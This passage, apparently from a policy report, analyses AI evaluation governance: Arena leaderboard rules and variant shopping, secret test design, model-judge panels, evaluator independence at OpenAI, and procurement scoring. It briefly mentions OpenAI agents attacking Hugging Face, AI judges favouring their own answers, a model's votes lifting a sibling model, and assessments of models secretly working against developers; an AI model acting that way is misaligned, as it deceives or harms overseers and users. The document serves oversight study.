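Removing models can make the scores of those that remain less reliable. The Bradley–Terry model can compare two models that never met only if a chain of battles connects them. For example, if A played B and B played C, the results can be used to compare A and C. If enough of the connecting models are retired, newer models may have little or no connection to older ones, in which case their scores can't be compared reliably. The calculation also assumes that a model's strength against its opponents stays the same, although the visitors and their requests change over the years.

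LMArena didn't dispute the count of removals in its reply. It promised to explain better how it retired models and to mark the retired ones.

### The rules in late 2026

Singh and colleagues asked for five changes. Arena's policy as of October 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, clearly adopts one.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
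|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers receive private scores and may withdraw a model during testing |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Developers may test several, within the system's capacity |
| Remove equal shares of closed and open models | No such rule |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience |
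| List every removed model | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles |

Arena did tighten other rules. If a model goes on the leaderboard before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the public will get an identical model, and Arena removes the entry if it finds a difference. This rule addresses the Llama 4 problem. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer can't stop the test or block the score.

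Scores from private testing now count as preliminary until the released model has collected "enough" new votes. In its 2025 reply, LMArena had proposed a threshold of 2,000 votes for developers that tested more than ten variants at once. The new rule covers everyone who tests privately, but its threshold is vaguer.

The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let developers choose a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request. The October version dropped any mention of this without much notice. The change matters because system prompts can alter a score a great deal, as they did in EigenBench's tests.

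The policy names no outside body to check that these rules are followed. Arena says anyone can audit the leaderboard because it publishes its ranking code, a log of changes to its method and part of its data. Outsiders can use these to check the arithmetic. But the policy doesn't require Arena to publish how many variants a developer tried or how the discarded ones scored, which outsiders would need to know to detect shopping. The policy also omits the promise that nobody can pay for a listing, and unwritten rules did little to protect Doing Business.

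### Tests that developers can't predict

Once the rules of a test are published, developers know what to train for. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues at Stanford and Harvard, proposes drawing the test tasks at random and keeping them private until the developer has committed to a model. The proposal is meant for a developer that neglects every skill it knows the test leaves out but doesn't cheat by memorising questions.

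Suppose that ten abilities matter to the public and an evaluator can test only three. If the developer knows which three, working on the other seven won't improve its score. If it doesn't know, neglecting any of the ten could lower its score. The developer may even prepare for abilities the evaluator has never thought of, because it can't tell which ones those are. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee such broad effort when some abilities lie outside the set.

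The benefit of keeping a test secret depends on which tasks the developer expects it to cover. The developer's best response is to train for the tasks it thinks are likely, so secrecy works well if those are also the tasks that matter to society. A developer convinced that evaluators only test coding will train for coding, even if the test is secret.

Secrecy also wears out. A single random task gives a very noisy score, so an evaluator would want to use many, but each task it reveals teaches developers what to expect next time. In the case Truong and colleagues analyse, the developer knows every task that matters and starts with the right expectations. After the evaluator has revealed *m* tasks, the public's loss from the developer's narrower training is at most

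4*B* × *m* / (*m* + *F*)

where *F* is the number of tasks that matter and *B* is the largest difference between two models' scores on any one task.

If 1,000 tasks matter and a leaderboard uses ten of them each week, *m* is 100 after ten weeks and the loss can't exceed 0.36*B*. The loss can never exceed *B* anyway, so the formula gives no useful limit once the fraction reaches a quarter, which happens after about 33 weeks. With 50 tasks a week, this happens in the seventh week, but the scores are steadier. If a model's results vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, choosing tasks at random gives an error of about 6.3 points with ten tasks and 2.8 with 50.

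Writing new questions of the same kind doesn't solve this, because the developer has already learned how to handle them. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator has to use outside feedback to keep finding abilities it had overlooked and adding them to the test. They tested the theory only in a simulation built on an existing set of exam questions, so how real developers would respond is still unknown.

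Arena's visitors submit new questions every day, so memorising answers is nearly useless. But Truong and colleagues point out that Arena remains vulnerable to the biases of the people who choose to use it. Arena also shares conversations with developers that test unreleased models. If a developer tests 27 variants and each collects 1,000 votes, the current minimum for a stable score, the developer could see up to 27,000 conversations before committing to release any of them.

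### If the voters were models

The EigenBench paper gives Chatbot Arena as an example of human evaluation that doesn't scale. Replacing people with models makes it easier to collect votes, but also easier to test models privately. Meta needed Chatbot Arena's cooperation to show 27 variants to the site's visitors. A developer that knows the constitution used for scoring and can rent the judge models could test thousands of variants on its own computers and submit the best one. Requiring the developer to publish every official score wouldn't help, because the evaluator would never see the other variants. Keeping the scenarios and some of the judges secret until the developer has committed to a model would help more.

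Collecting new votes would also help less with a panel of eight models than with Arena, because Arena's voters change from week to week while the panel's preferences stay the same in every rerun. A developer that has trained its model to score well with those eight will keep its advantage however many verdicts the evaluator collects.

Access to data might become more equal, since any developer can query a publicly available judge as often as it can afford to. But a developer whose own model is on the panel would still have an advantage, because it knows how that judge was trained and can study the next version before anyone else.

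Removing a model does more harm in a peer-derived ranking, because it also removes a voter. In the earlier example, P and Q preferred P's answers while R preferred Q's, and a plain average of the three judges put Q first. If the evaluator retires R, P moves into first place, although neither P nor Q has changed. The evaluator would therefore need to set a rule for retiring judges as well as competitors before it knows which model a removal would help.

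Alignment rankings need the same written promise that the tested model is the one on sale, and someone still has to check it.

Arena has an advantage over a panel of models because it can compare the judges' verdicts with a large supply of human votes. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. An evaluator that used only AI judges would have had no human baseline for measuring this difference.

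## Who pays for outside evaluation of frontier AI

Arena earns its money from developers whose models it ranks. Some organisations that test frontier models (the most capable ones) for safety take no money from developers, but they still need access to unreleased models and permission to publish their findings. Only the developer can grant these, so it can influence an evaluator without paying it.

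According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems still get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies.

### Developers choose their examiners

The best-known evaluators are research groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, has also tested several models before release. Commercial firms compete for some of the same work. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026).

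The field is small, and people move between its organizations. Bak-Coleman (2026) reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that a METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, also advised Transluce at its founding. He has since co-founded AIUC, a company with its own certificate for AI agents. AI companies told Curi that the research community has always been close-knit and that people from leading labs are well suited to evaluating models. They are probably right, but in such a close-knit community, evaluators without any ties to developers are hard to find.

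In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, the government called on developers to have outside auditors or evaluators check their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, or restrict the evaluator to a few risks and let customers assume a favourable report covers the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection doesn't depend on that financial interest.

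A week before the accord, OpenAI set out four areas that it wanted outsiders to test and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the developer time to fix problems before the evaluator publishes them. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it also means that the company is helping to write the rules for its own evaluation.

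### OpenAI's embedded assessments

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, much as resident inspectors work at nuclear power plants. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the first to pledge to give such evaluators the access its employees have, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12. Altman's promise followed the news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

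In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators for a pilot.

| Evaluator | What it will assess | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
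| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, public results on released models only |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also sees the report before publication and can request redactions.

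Transluce has some protection in return. It keeps editorial control and can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report. If OpenAI executives won't settle a dispute, Transluce can take it to that committee.

Apollo's terms are similar, but as Mowshowitz quotes them, they also bar Apollo from publishing information from talks with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but it can remove confidential evidence behind the finding, which may leave readers with a conclusion they can't check. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain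 such limits an essential part of the agreement.

Several safety researchers say this falls well short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complains that only two of the evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage employees who have something awkward to report.

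OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but he seems right to conclude that they don't meet Altman's commitment.

Goodfire's role is harder to call independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to the developer it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

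Early in November, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to NPR, the report alarmed some people in the field and led to calls for new regulation. An evaluator can evidently publish worrying findings even when it depends on the developer for access.

### The Forum's minimum conditions

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation and research organisations. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Transluce's chief executive, signed the forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions. Eight weeks later, Transluce announced its pilot at OpenAI. The pilot's terms meet some of the conditions but not others.

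| The Forum's condition | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers don't own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and make no payment that depends on its findings | No payment, but free computing, devices and workspace |
| Developers use several evaluators with different expertise | Four evaluators |
| Evaluators can publish, with only time-limited redactions for a few reasons, such as privacy or security | OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
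| Developers don't retaliate, and evaluators can count on funding even after unflattering findings | No fee for OpenAI to withdraw, but OpenAI decides on further access |
| Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees | Much less access than that |

Transluce has been open about these gaps and calls the pilot a first step. But the comparison shows how little bargaining power an evaluator has. If Transluce had insisted on the Forum's conditions, OpenAI could have gone ahead with the other three evaluators, and the public would have learned less.

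The ban on publishing results about internal-only models can also distort relative scores, because a ranking can include only the models that developers let the evaluator write about. If one developer's most worrying model is still internal, the ranking will omit it, and the developer may look safer than its rivals.

### What AEF-1 requires and what it only discloses

AEF-1 is the Forum's general standard for outside evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to December 4, 2025, and describes it as a standard and a checklist. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun using it.

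According to the passages that Bak-Coleman quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), AEF-1 prohibits the developer under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, but it asks the evaluator to disclose conflicts of interest clearly. For example, an evaluator must report a competitor's shareholding, and the checklist asks whether any staff on the project also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

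An evaluator can therefore satisfy AEF-1 while having serious conflicts of interest, as long as it reports them. This is reasonable in a field with so few experts, because a strict ban might leave nobody to do the work. But disclosure protects people only if they read it, and a procurement officer who sees that a model ranked second of fifteen may never open the checklist. If the fifteen models come from ten developers, the officer would also need to know the evaluator's ties to all ten, because any of them could benefit from the ranking.

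### Past jobs and future ones

Bak-Coleman objects that the checklist covers only people who work for both sides at the same time. It would miss someone who left the developer last month, recently finished consulting for it or has a job offer from it. Scientific journals usually look further back. *PNAS*, for instance, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

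His examples come from two reports that the AI Evaluator Forum cites as early uses of AEF-1, and from METR's assessment of Anthropic. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job. A co-author of Transluce's report on mental health had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the safety documentation of GPT-4o, one of the models in the report. In the Anthropic assessment, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

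The Anthropic case is less damning than it sounds, because Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures in METR's own report. METR evidently revealed the job talks even though the checklist didn't cover them, which is to its credit. The omission is a weakness in the checklist, since a less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer without mentioning the talks. None of the three examples shows that a tie changed a finding.

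To address this, the checklist could ask about employment, consulting and job talks over the past few years, and an evaluator could keep anyone with a recent tie off the project. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessments already cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually delay moves between evaluator and developer.

### Control by a competitor

AEF-1's rule on control applies only to the developer under evaluation. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the reverse, without breaking the rule. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology address the same problem in medical guidelines by counting an expert's tie to a company as relevant if the company's product competes with one the guideline discusses. An expert with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations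 it affects.

Bak-Coleman uses Goodfire as his example because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025 and it is now assessing OpenAI. He notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's shares if Anthropic still holds them, and that no one has publicly announced that Anthropic has any control over the company.

The Forum's letter is stricter on this point than its standard, AEF-1. The letter says frontier AI companies in general should not own or govern embedded evaluators, which would cover competitors as well as the developer under evaluation. It might still allow a small shareholding like Anthropic's, depending on what "owned" means. The Forum could close most of the gap by copying the letter's wording into AEF-1.

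Competitors' influence is especially dangerous when the score is relative, because an evaluator can move Anthropic up a place by marking OpenAI down, without making any claim about Anthropic's models.

### The next invitation

An evaluator that takes no fee may still want the developer to invite it back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this pressure, which can exist even if the developer never makes a threat or discusses the matter. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. Transluce has a reason to want that assessment to happen, and OpenAI will have read the first report by then.

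Suppose a lenient evaluator has a 90% chance of being invited back after each assessment and a harsh one has a 60% chance. An evaluator with probability *p* of being invited back each time can expect *p* / (1 − *p*) further assessments, which is nine for the lenient evaluator and 1.5 for the harsh one, although the developer has paid neither of them.

The market can also become more lenient without any evaluator changing its standards. If it starts with ten lenient and ten harsh evaluators, about seven lenient and two harsh ones would still have access after three rounds of invitations. An overseer who surveyed the remaining evaluators would find that most thought well of the developer's models, and each of those opinions could be sincere.

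A written promise to publish refusals, like the one Transluce obtained, helps only while an assessment is under way. Outsiders could detect the problem afterwards only if the developer published the name of every evaluator it had worked with and why each relationship ended.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

Evaluators that refuse developers' fees often rely on charitable donations. Bak-Coleman traces many of the Forum's members to a network of donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. Some of these donors have also invested in AI companies. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in developers and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He also objects that AEF-1 does not require disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies.

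METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, but critics also point to personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to a safety researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that the appointment came after the investigation ended.

Bak-Coleman judges such ties by the test in METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He compares them to oil companies' investors funding a charity that funds environmental inspectors. He expects the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs, but argues that public trust depends on the structure, whatever the individuals intend.

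The comparison with oil is only partly fair, because an oil investor would want a favorable report, while a donor who gives because AI seems dangerous might welcome an alarming one. A donor with shares in a single developer might prefer alarming findings about its rivals. The direction of any bias is therefore hard to predict, which is a good reason to disclose donors' holdings by company. Those holdings are weak evidence that evaluators are too lenient with developers.

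After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the Forum's work pointed him to AEF-1, which led him to write a second. The second post appeared on December 3, 2026, and seems to have received no public reply yet. Only a few new lines in the standard would be needed to address his complaints about recent jobs and competitors. Future access and donors' money are harder to deal with, because evaluators need both and have few other sources for them.

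### Whether developers act on what evaluators find

An independent report does little good if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, going back to March 2023. Of the 1,120 findings in these reports, the researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard.

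Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a concrete step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and said publicly that the finding had prompted it. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

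Companies may have acted on some of the findings in the 86%, since a developer might fix a problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator. If companies had secretly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 57% of the significant findings instead of the visible 14%. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. The Belfer Center concludes that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing problems and checking the repairs, as in food, drugs and finance. Few AI evaluators have the backing of a regulator as ready to punish as the one in Gujarat.

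A badly designed requirement can also produce audits that change little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that made employers audit AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

The Center, a policy group and member of the Forum, warns that a poor system of outside assessment could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Evaluators therefore need to start from the harms that matter and choose tests that would detect them. A relative alignment score does this badly if it only compares how kind several models sound. An agency might use the models to screen benefit claims, where the serious harms are wrong refusals, which such a score doesn't measure.

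### A clearinghouse that would assign the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress have a federal clearinghouse, rather than developers, choose the firm for each audit. The clearinghouse would choose from firms it had accredited against minimum standards, and it would oversee them directly. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the system.

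Government institutes and academics publish evaluations of AI models, so the memo exaggerates when it starts from the premise that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors they choose. But the premise is close to true for unreleased models, which outsiders can test only if the developer agrees.

The proposal resembles the board that Senator Franken wanted for credit ratings. Auditors would not have to please a developer to be invited back, because their future work would come from the clearinghouse. They would also be less vulnerable to losing a developer's fees. If five developers each paid a fifth of the fees and one left after a harsh report, the auditors as a group would lose a fifth of that income, whereas an auditor working only for that developer would lose all of its fee income. The protection would be weaker if one or two large developers paid most of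 the fees.

Joining the clearinghouse would be voluntary, which is its weak point. Developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join, and a member could threaten to leave. An auditor assigned by the clearinghouse would still need access to the model, so the rules would have to specify what members must show and what happens if they refuse. Assigning auditors may also not be enough on its own, since it was only one part of the Gujarat reform.

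Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a simpler change, in which leading developers would pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, would help to start it. The plan argues that charitable support is too unpredictable and small to sustain the field. Pooling the money would stop a single company from punishing an evaluator by withholding a fee, but all developers would still share an interest in mild evaluations, and an industry association is badly placed to resist that interest.

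### Government testers and political pressure

A government could pay for the tests itself instead of relying on developers' money. The United States has a small body for this in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Public testers don't need to win a developer's next contract, but they answer to politicians, who may care about how a result affects a favoured company or the government's own policy.

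In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that the commerce secretary had invited both men six months earlier to help manage CAISSI, so the plan may have formalised an existing arrangement.

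The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' version of the same story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

Such a change can have innocent reasons. AI safety concerns several departments, and a White House official cited coordination problems to The Information. Agencies that test cars and medicines also belong to the executive branch, and people still rely on their work. But unlike a formal reporting line, an informal one leaves no clear record of who asked for what, so staff who object may have nothing to cite, as happened at Doing Business.

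The Federation of American Scientists cites political pressure as a reason for its clearinghouse. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so the government should oversee private auditors instead of running all the tests itself. That would put some distance between politicians and individual findings, but whoever controls accreditation could still pressure an auditor by threatening to revoke it.

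Public and private evaluators could still check each other, because their funders want different things. A developer can't easily influence a government laboratory's budget, and a White House official can't withdraw a private evaluator's access to a model. But this check works only if both kinds of evaluator publish their work. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed any of CAISSI's findings, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it did, because CAISSI publishes no research.

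## How a score would enter government purchasing

The US government buys AI models as well as testing them, and suppliers must accept its terms to win contracts. In July 2025 the White House issued Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only AI models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has since written a clause for AI purchases that covers both data protection and the model's behaviour. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026.

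### Truth-seeking and neutrality

An early draft of the clause followed the order closely, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. The draft required answers to be truthful, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. It barred suppliers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, and gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma.

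An agency can test truthfulness with questions that have known answers. Neutrality is harder to test, because people disagree about what a neutral answer looks like. *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) cites tests by The Washington Post in which only two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, gave neutral answers to policy questions most of the time. ChatGPT-5.5 leaned left in the vast majority of its answers. An agency that required neutral answers most of the time would have had two leading models to choose from. Frazier and Reddie say it is still unclear how much skew should rule a model out.

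### What the clause lets the government do

According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product that handles government data, but not when a supplier uses AI only internally. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own regulations, so it works as policy until GSA completes a formal rule.

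*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, FedScoop, 2026) quotes a broad testing provision, which gives the government the right to run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". An alignment score could enter a federal contract through the last phrase, since an agency could name the score as one of its factors.

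The government can also run its benchmarks on the system as its own staff will use it, and the supplier must make its best efforts to provide the tools for this (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). These tests would catch a supplier that entered one version of a model in a ranking and delivered another, as Meta did with Llama 4, and the results would include the effect of the agency's own instructions.

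It is less clear what evidence of neutrality a supplier must provide. GSA dropped its list of unbiased AI principles from the final clause, and suppliers now need only make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. But they must still hand over documentation and testing methods tied to those principles on request, according to *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026).

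If something goes wrong, the government may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. Suppliers must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. They have seven days to report any material change that makes the model more biased, less truthful or less well guarded. Zava points out that the seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, so an agency may already have been using the worse model for some time. If the government ends a contract for cause, the supplier is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the value of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

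None of these provisions sets a pass mark. The government can test a model and stop using it, but a supplier can't tell from them what result would be good enough.

### What suppliers and critics objected to

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft, partly over its unbiased AI principles and partly over the possible exclusion of open-source models (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, said the draft placed unworkable duties on developers of open-weight models. A company that sells a service built on a downloaded model may have no contract with the developer, and so no way to make the developer supply test records.

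GSA accepted some of this. The final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and it exempts fully open models from the requirement to pass on its foreign-control terms. The exemption doesn't cover open-weight models, whose weights are public but whose code and data are not.

Baker Botts had complained that the early draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure, and the final clause still gives none. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the government should test models for bias, but that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar who welcomed the removal of the principles, called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the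 Center for Democracy and Technology thought an official could still use the remaining language to pressure a supplier, though less easily than before.

A vague standard makes a numerical score more attractive. An official who has to defend a choice between two models may prefer citing a rating to explaining what counts as ideological. Agencies also face little restriction on using a score, because no federal acquisition rule governs how they use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

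The reported terms of the clause don't mention ranks or peer-derived scores. No government or regulator seems to have publicly used a peer-derived alignment score, so the way one would work in a tender still has to be designed.

### Comparing models with public panels

Frazier and Reddie would give preference to models that reason as the public does, a quality they call public reasoning fidelity. For each field, such as policing or the courts, a committee would write hypothetical cases and assemble the facts and competing arguments. A panel of randomly chosen people would decide the cases and give its reasons. A panel for immigration cases, for example, would reflect the communities that appear before immigration courts.

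The models would then get the same material, and the committee would compare their decisions and reasons with the panel's. A model that reached the panel's decision for reasons the panel rejected would score lower than one that matched the panel on both. The committee would keep the cases secret until testing began, so that developers couldn't train on them.

This method compares each model with the panel rather than with other models. If every model became harsher towards asylum seekers in the same way, a peer-derived ranking might not change, but every model would move away from the panel. A developer also couldn't raise its score by entering more models, because models don't vote.

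Frazier and Reddie acknowledge the weaknesses. Their measure scores models on similarity to the public rather than good judgment, so a model that finds a better answer than the panel loses points. Once contracts depended on the score, developers would train for it and might neglect methods that help models reason better. Officials who relied on the winning model might also start to think like it, and policy proposals could become too uniform.

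Some questions have no single public view to match. If half of a panel wants the strictness of a gun law set at 2 out of 10 and the other half wants 8, a model that answers 5 matches the average but not the view of anyone on the panel. On such questions, Frazier and Reddie would test whether a model can present each side fairly. On technical questions, such as how much capital a regional bank should hold, they concede that the panel may follow whichever expert explanation is most persuasive. In that case, the score would depend on the committee that wrote the material.

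Chance can also affect a model's score. If 52% of the public favours a decision, a random panel of 101 people will vote against it about one time in three. Frazier and Reddie propose a fresh panel for each round, which is hard to pack with supporters but could change a model's score between rounds even if the public and the model stayed the same. Larger panels or many cases would reduce this noise.

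The proposal calls for Congress to put a commission in charge. Its members would serve staggered six-year terms and could be removed only for cause, and the number from any one party would be limited. The commission would sit within the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which looks like a poor choice given later reports that the centre's officials were answering informally to the White House.

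Another gap in the proposal, which Frazier and Reddie don't discuss, is that the closest model could still be very far from the public. Their score measures each model's distance from the public, but the purchasing preference goes to whichever model is closest. An agency would also need to require a minimum level of agreement. Otherwise it would only be comparing models with each other, and would lose the benefit of measuring them against the public.

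### Grades with fixed cut-offs and grades with a reference system

EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) grades 17 models on topics such as human rights, democracy and historical accuracy. A model needs an average of 80 out of 100 for an A, 65 for a B and 50 for a C. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the only A, with 81, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed an A by one point. Because the cut-offs are fixed, a new competitor can't change either grade.

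However, a model with a good average can still score poorly on individual components. A tender that required at least a B overall would admit 16 of the 17 models, but one that required at least 65 on every component would admit only the two Claude models. Four of the models with a B scored below 50 on one component, which would be a D on its own. A buyer who cares about that component needs to set a separate minimum for it.

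The index isn't ready for such use anyway. EuroSafeAI calls the results preliminary, which is hard to reconcile with the word "certificate". It also describes four equally weighted dimensions, but every overall score equals the average of only three.

The first version of AILuminate, a safety benchmark released by the engineering consortium MLCommons in December 2024, combined fixed and relative grading. The top grade required fewer than one violating answer in 1,000. The other grades depended on how a system compared with a reference system based on smaller open models. A system with less than half as many violations as the reference was "very good", one with up to 1.5 times as many was "good", one with up to three times as many was "fair", and anything worse was "poor".

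The four invented models from earlier violated a constitution in 1, 2, 4 and 8 of every 100 answers in spring, and ten times as often by autumn. Against a reference system with 3 violations per 100 answers, their spring grades would be very good, good, good and fair. In autumn all four grades would be poor, showing a decline that Elo ratings missed. But if the evaluator replaced the reference in autumn with newer models that had declined as much, to 30 violations per 100, all four models would get their spring grades again. A buyer can rely on these grades only if the reference stays the same or the evaluator tests the new reference against the old one and publishes the difference.

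### A tender that admits the top three of eight

Suppose a benefits office wants an AI assistant to help claimants and draft decisions. Eight models, S to Z, enter, and only the three with the highest peer-derived ratings may submit a price. The office could use either of two constitutions, one about kindness and one about candour. Candour here means that a model admits doubt and corrects its own mistakes.

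| Model | Rating for kindness | Rating for candour |
|---|---|---|
| S | 1543 | 1478 |
| T | 1532 | 1532 |
| U | 1513 | 1461 |
| V | 1507 | 1493 |
| W | 1493 | 1537 |
| X | 1478 | 1520 |
| Y | 1461 | 1470 |
| Z | 1452 | 1493 |

S, T and U qualify under the kindness constitution, while W, T and X qualify under the candour constitution. A benefits office could reasonably want both qualities, but choosing one constitution over the other replaces two of the three qualifying bidders. These figures are invented, but EigenBench found larger swings between real constitutions.

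Now suppose the office chooses kindness and V's developer enters a second, cheaper model, V-mini. For simplicity, assume the eight original judges divide their trust in the same way. They give V-mini 6% of it and reduce the other models' shares in proportion. V-mini gives 20% of its own trust to V and 10% each to itself and the other seven models. V-mini finishes last with a rating of 1400, so it has no chance of a contract. But its votes lift V to 1523, just ahead of U at 1521, and V takes U's place among the bidders. A model's ordinary preference for others in its family could be enough to cause this.

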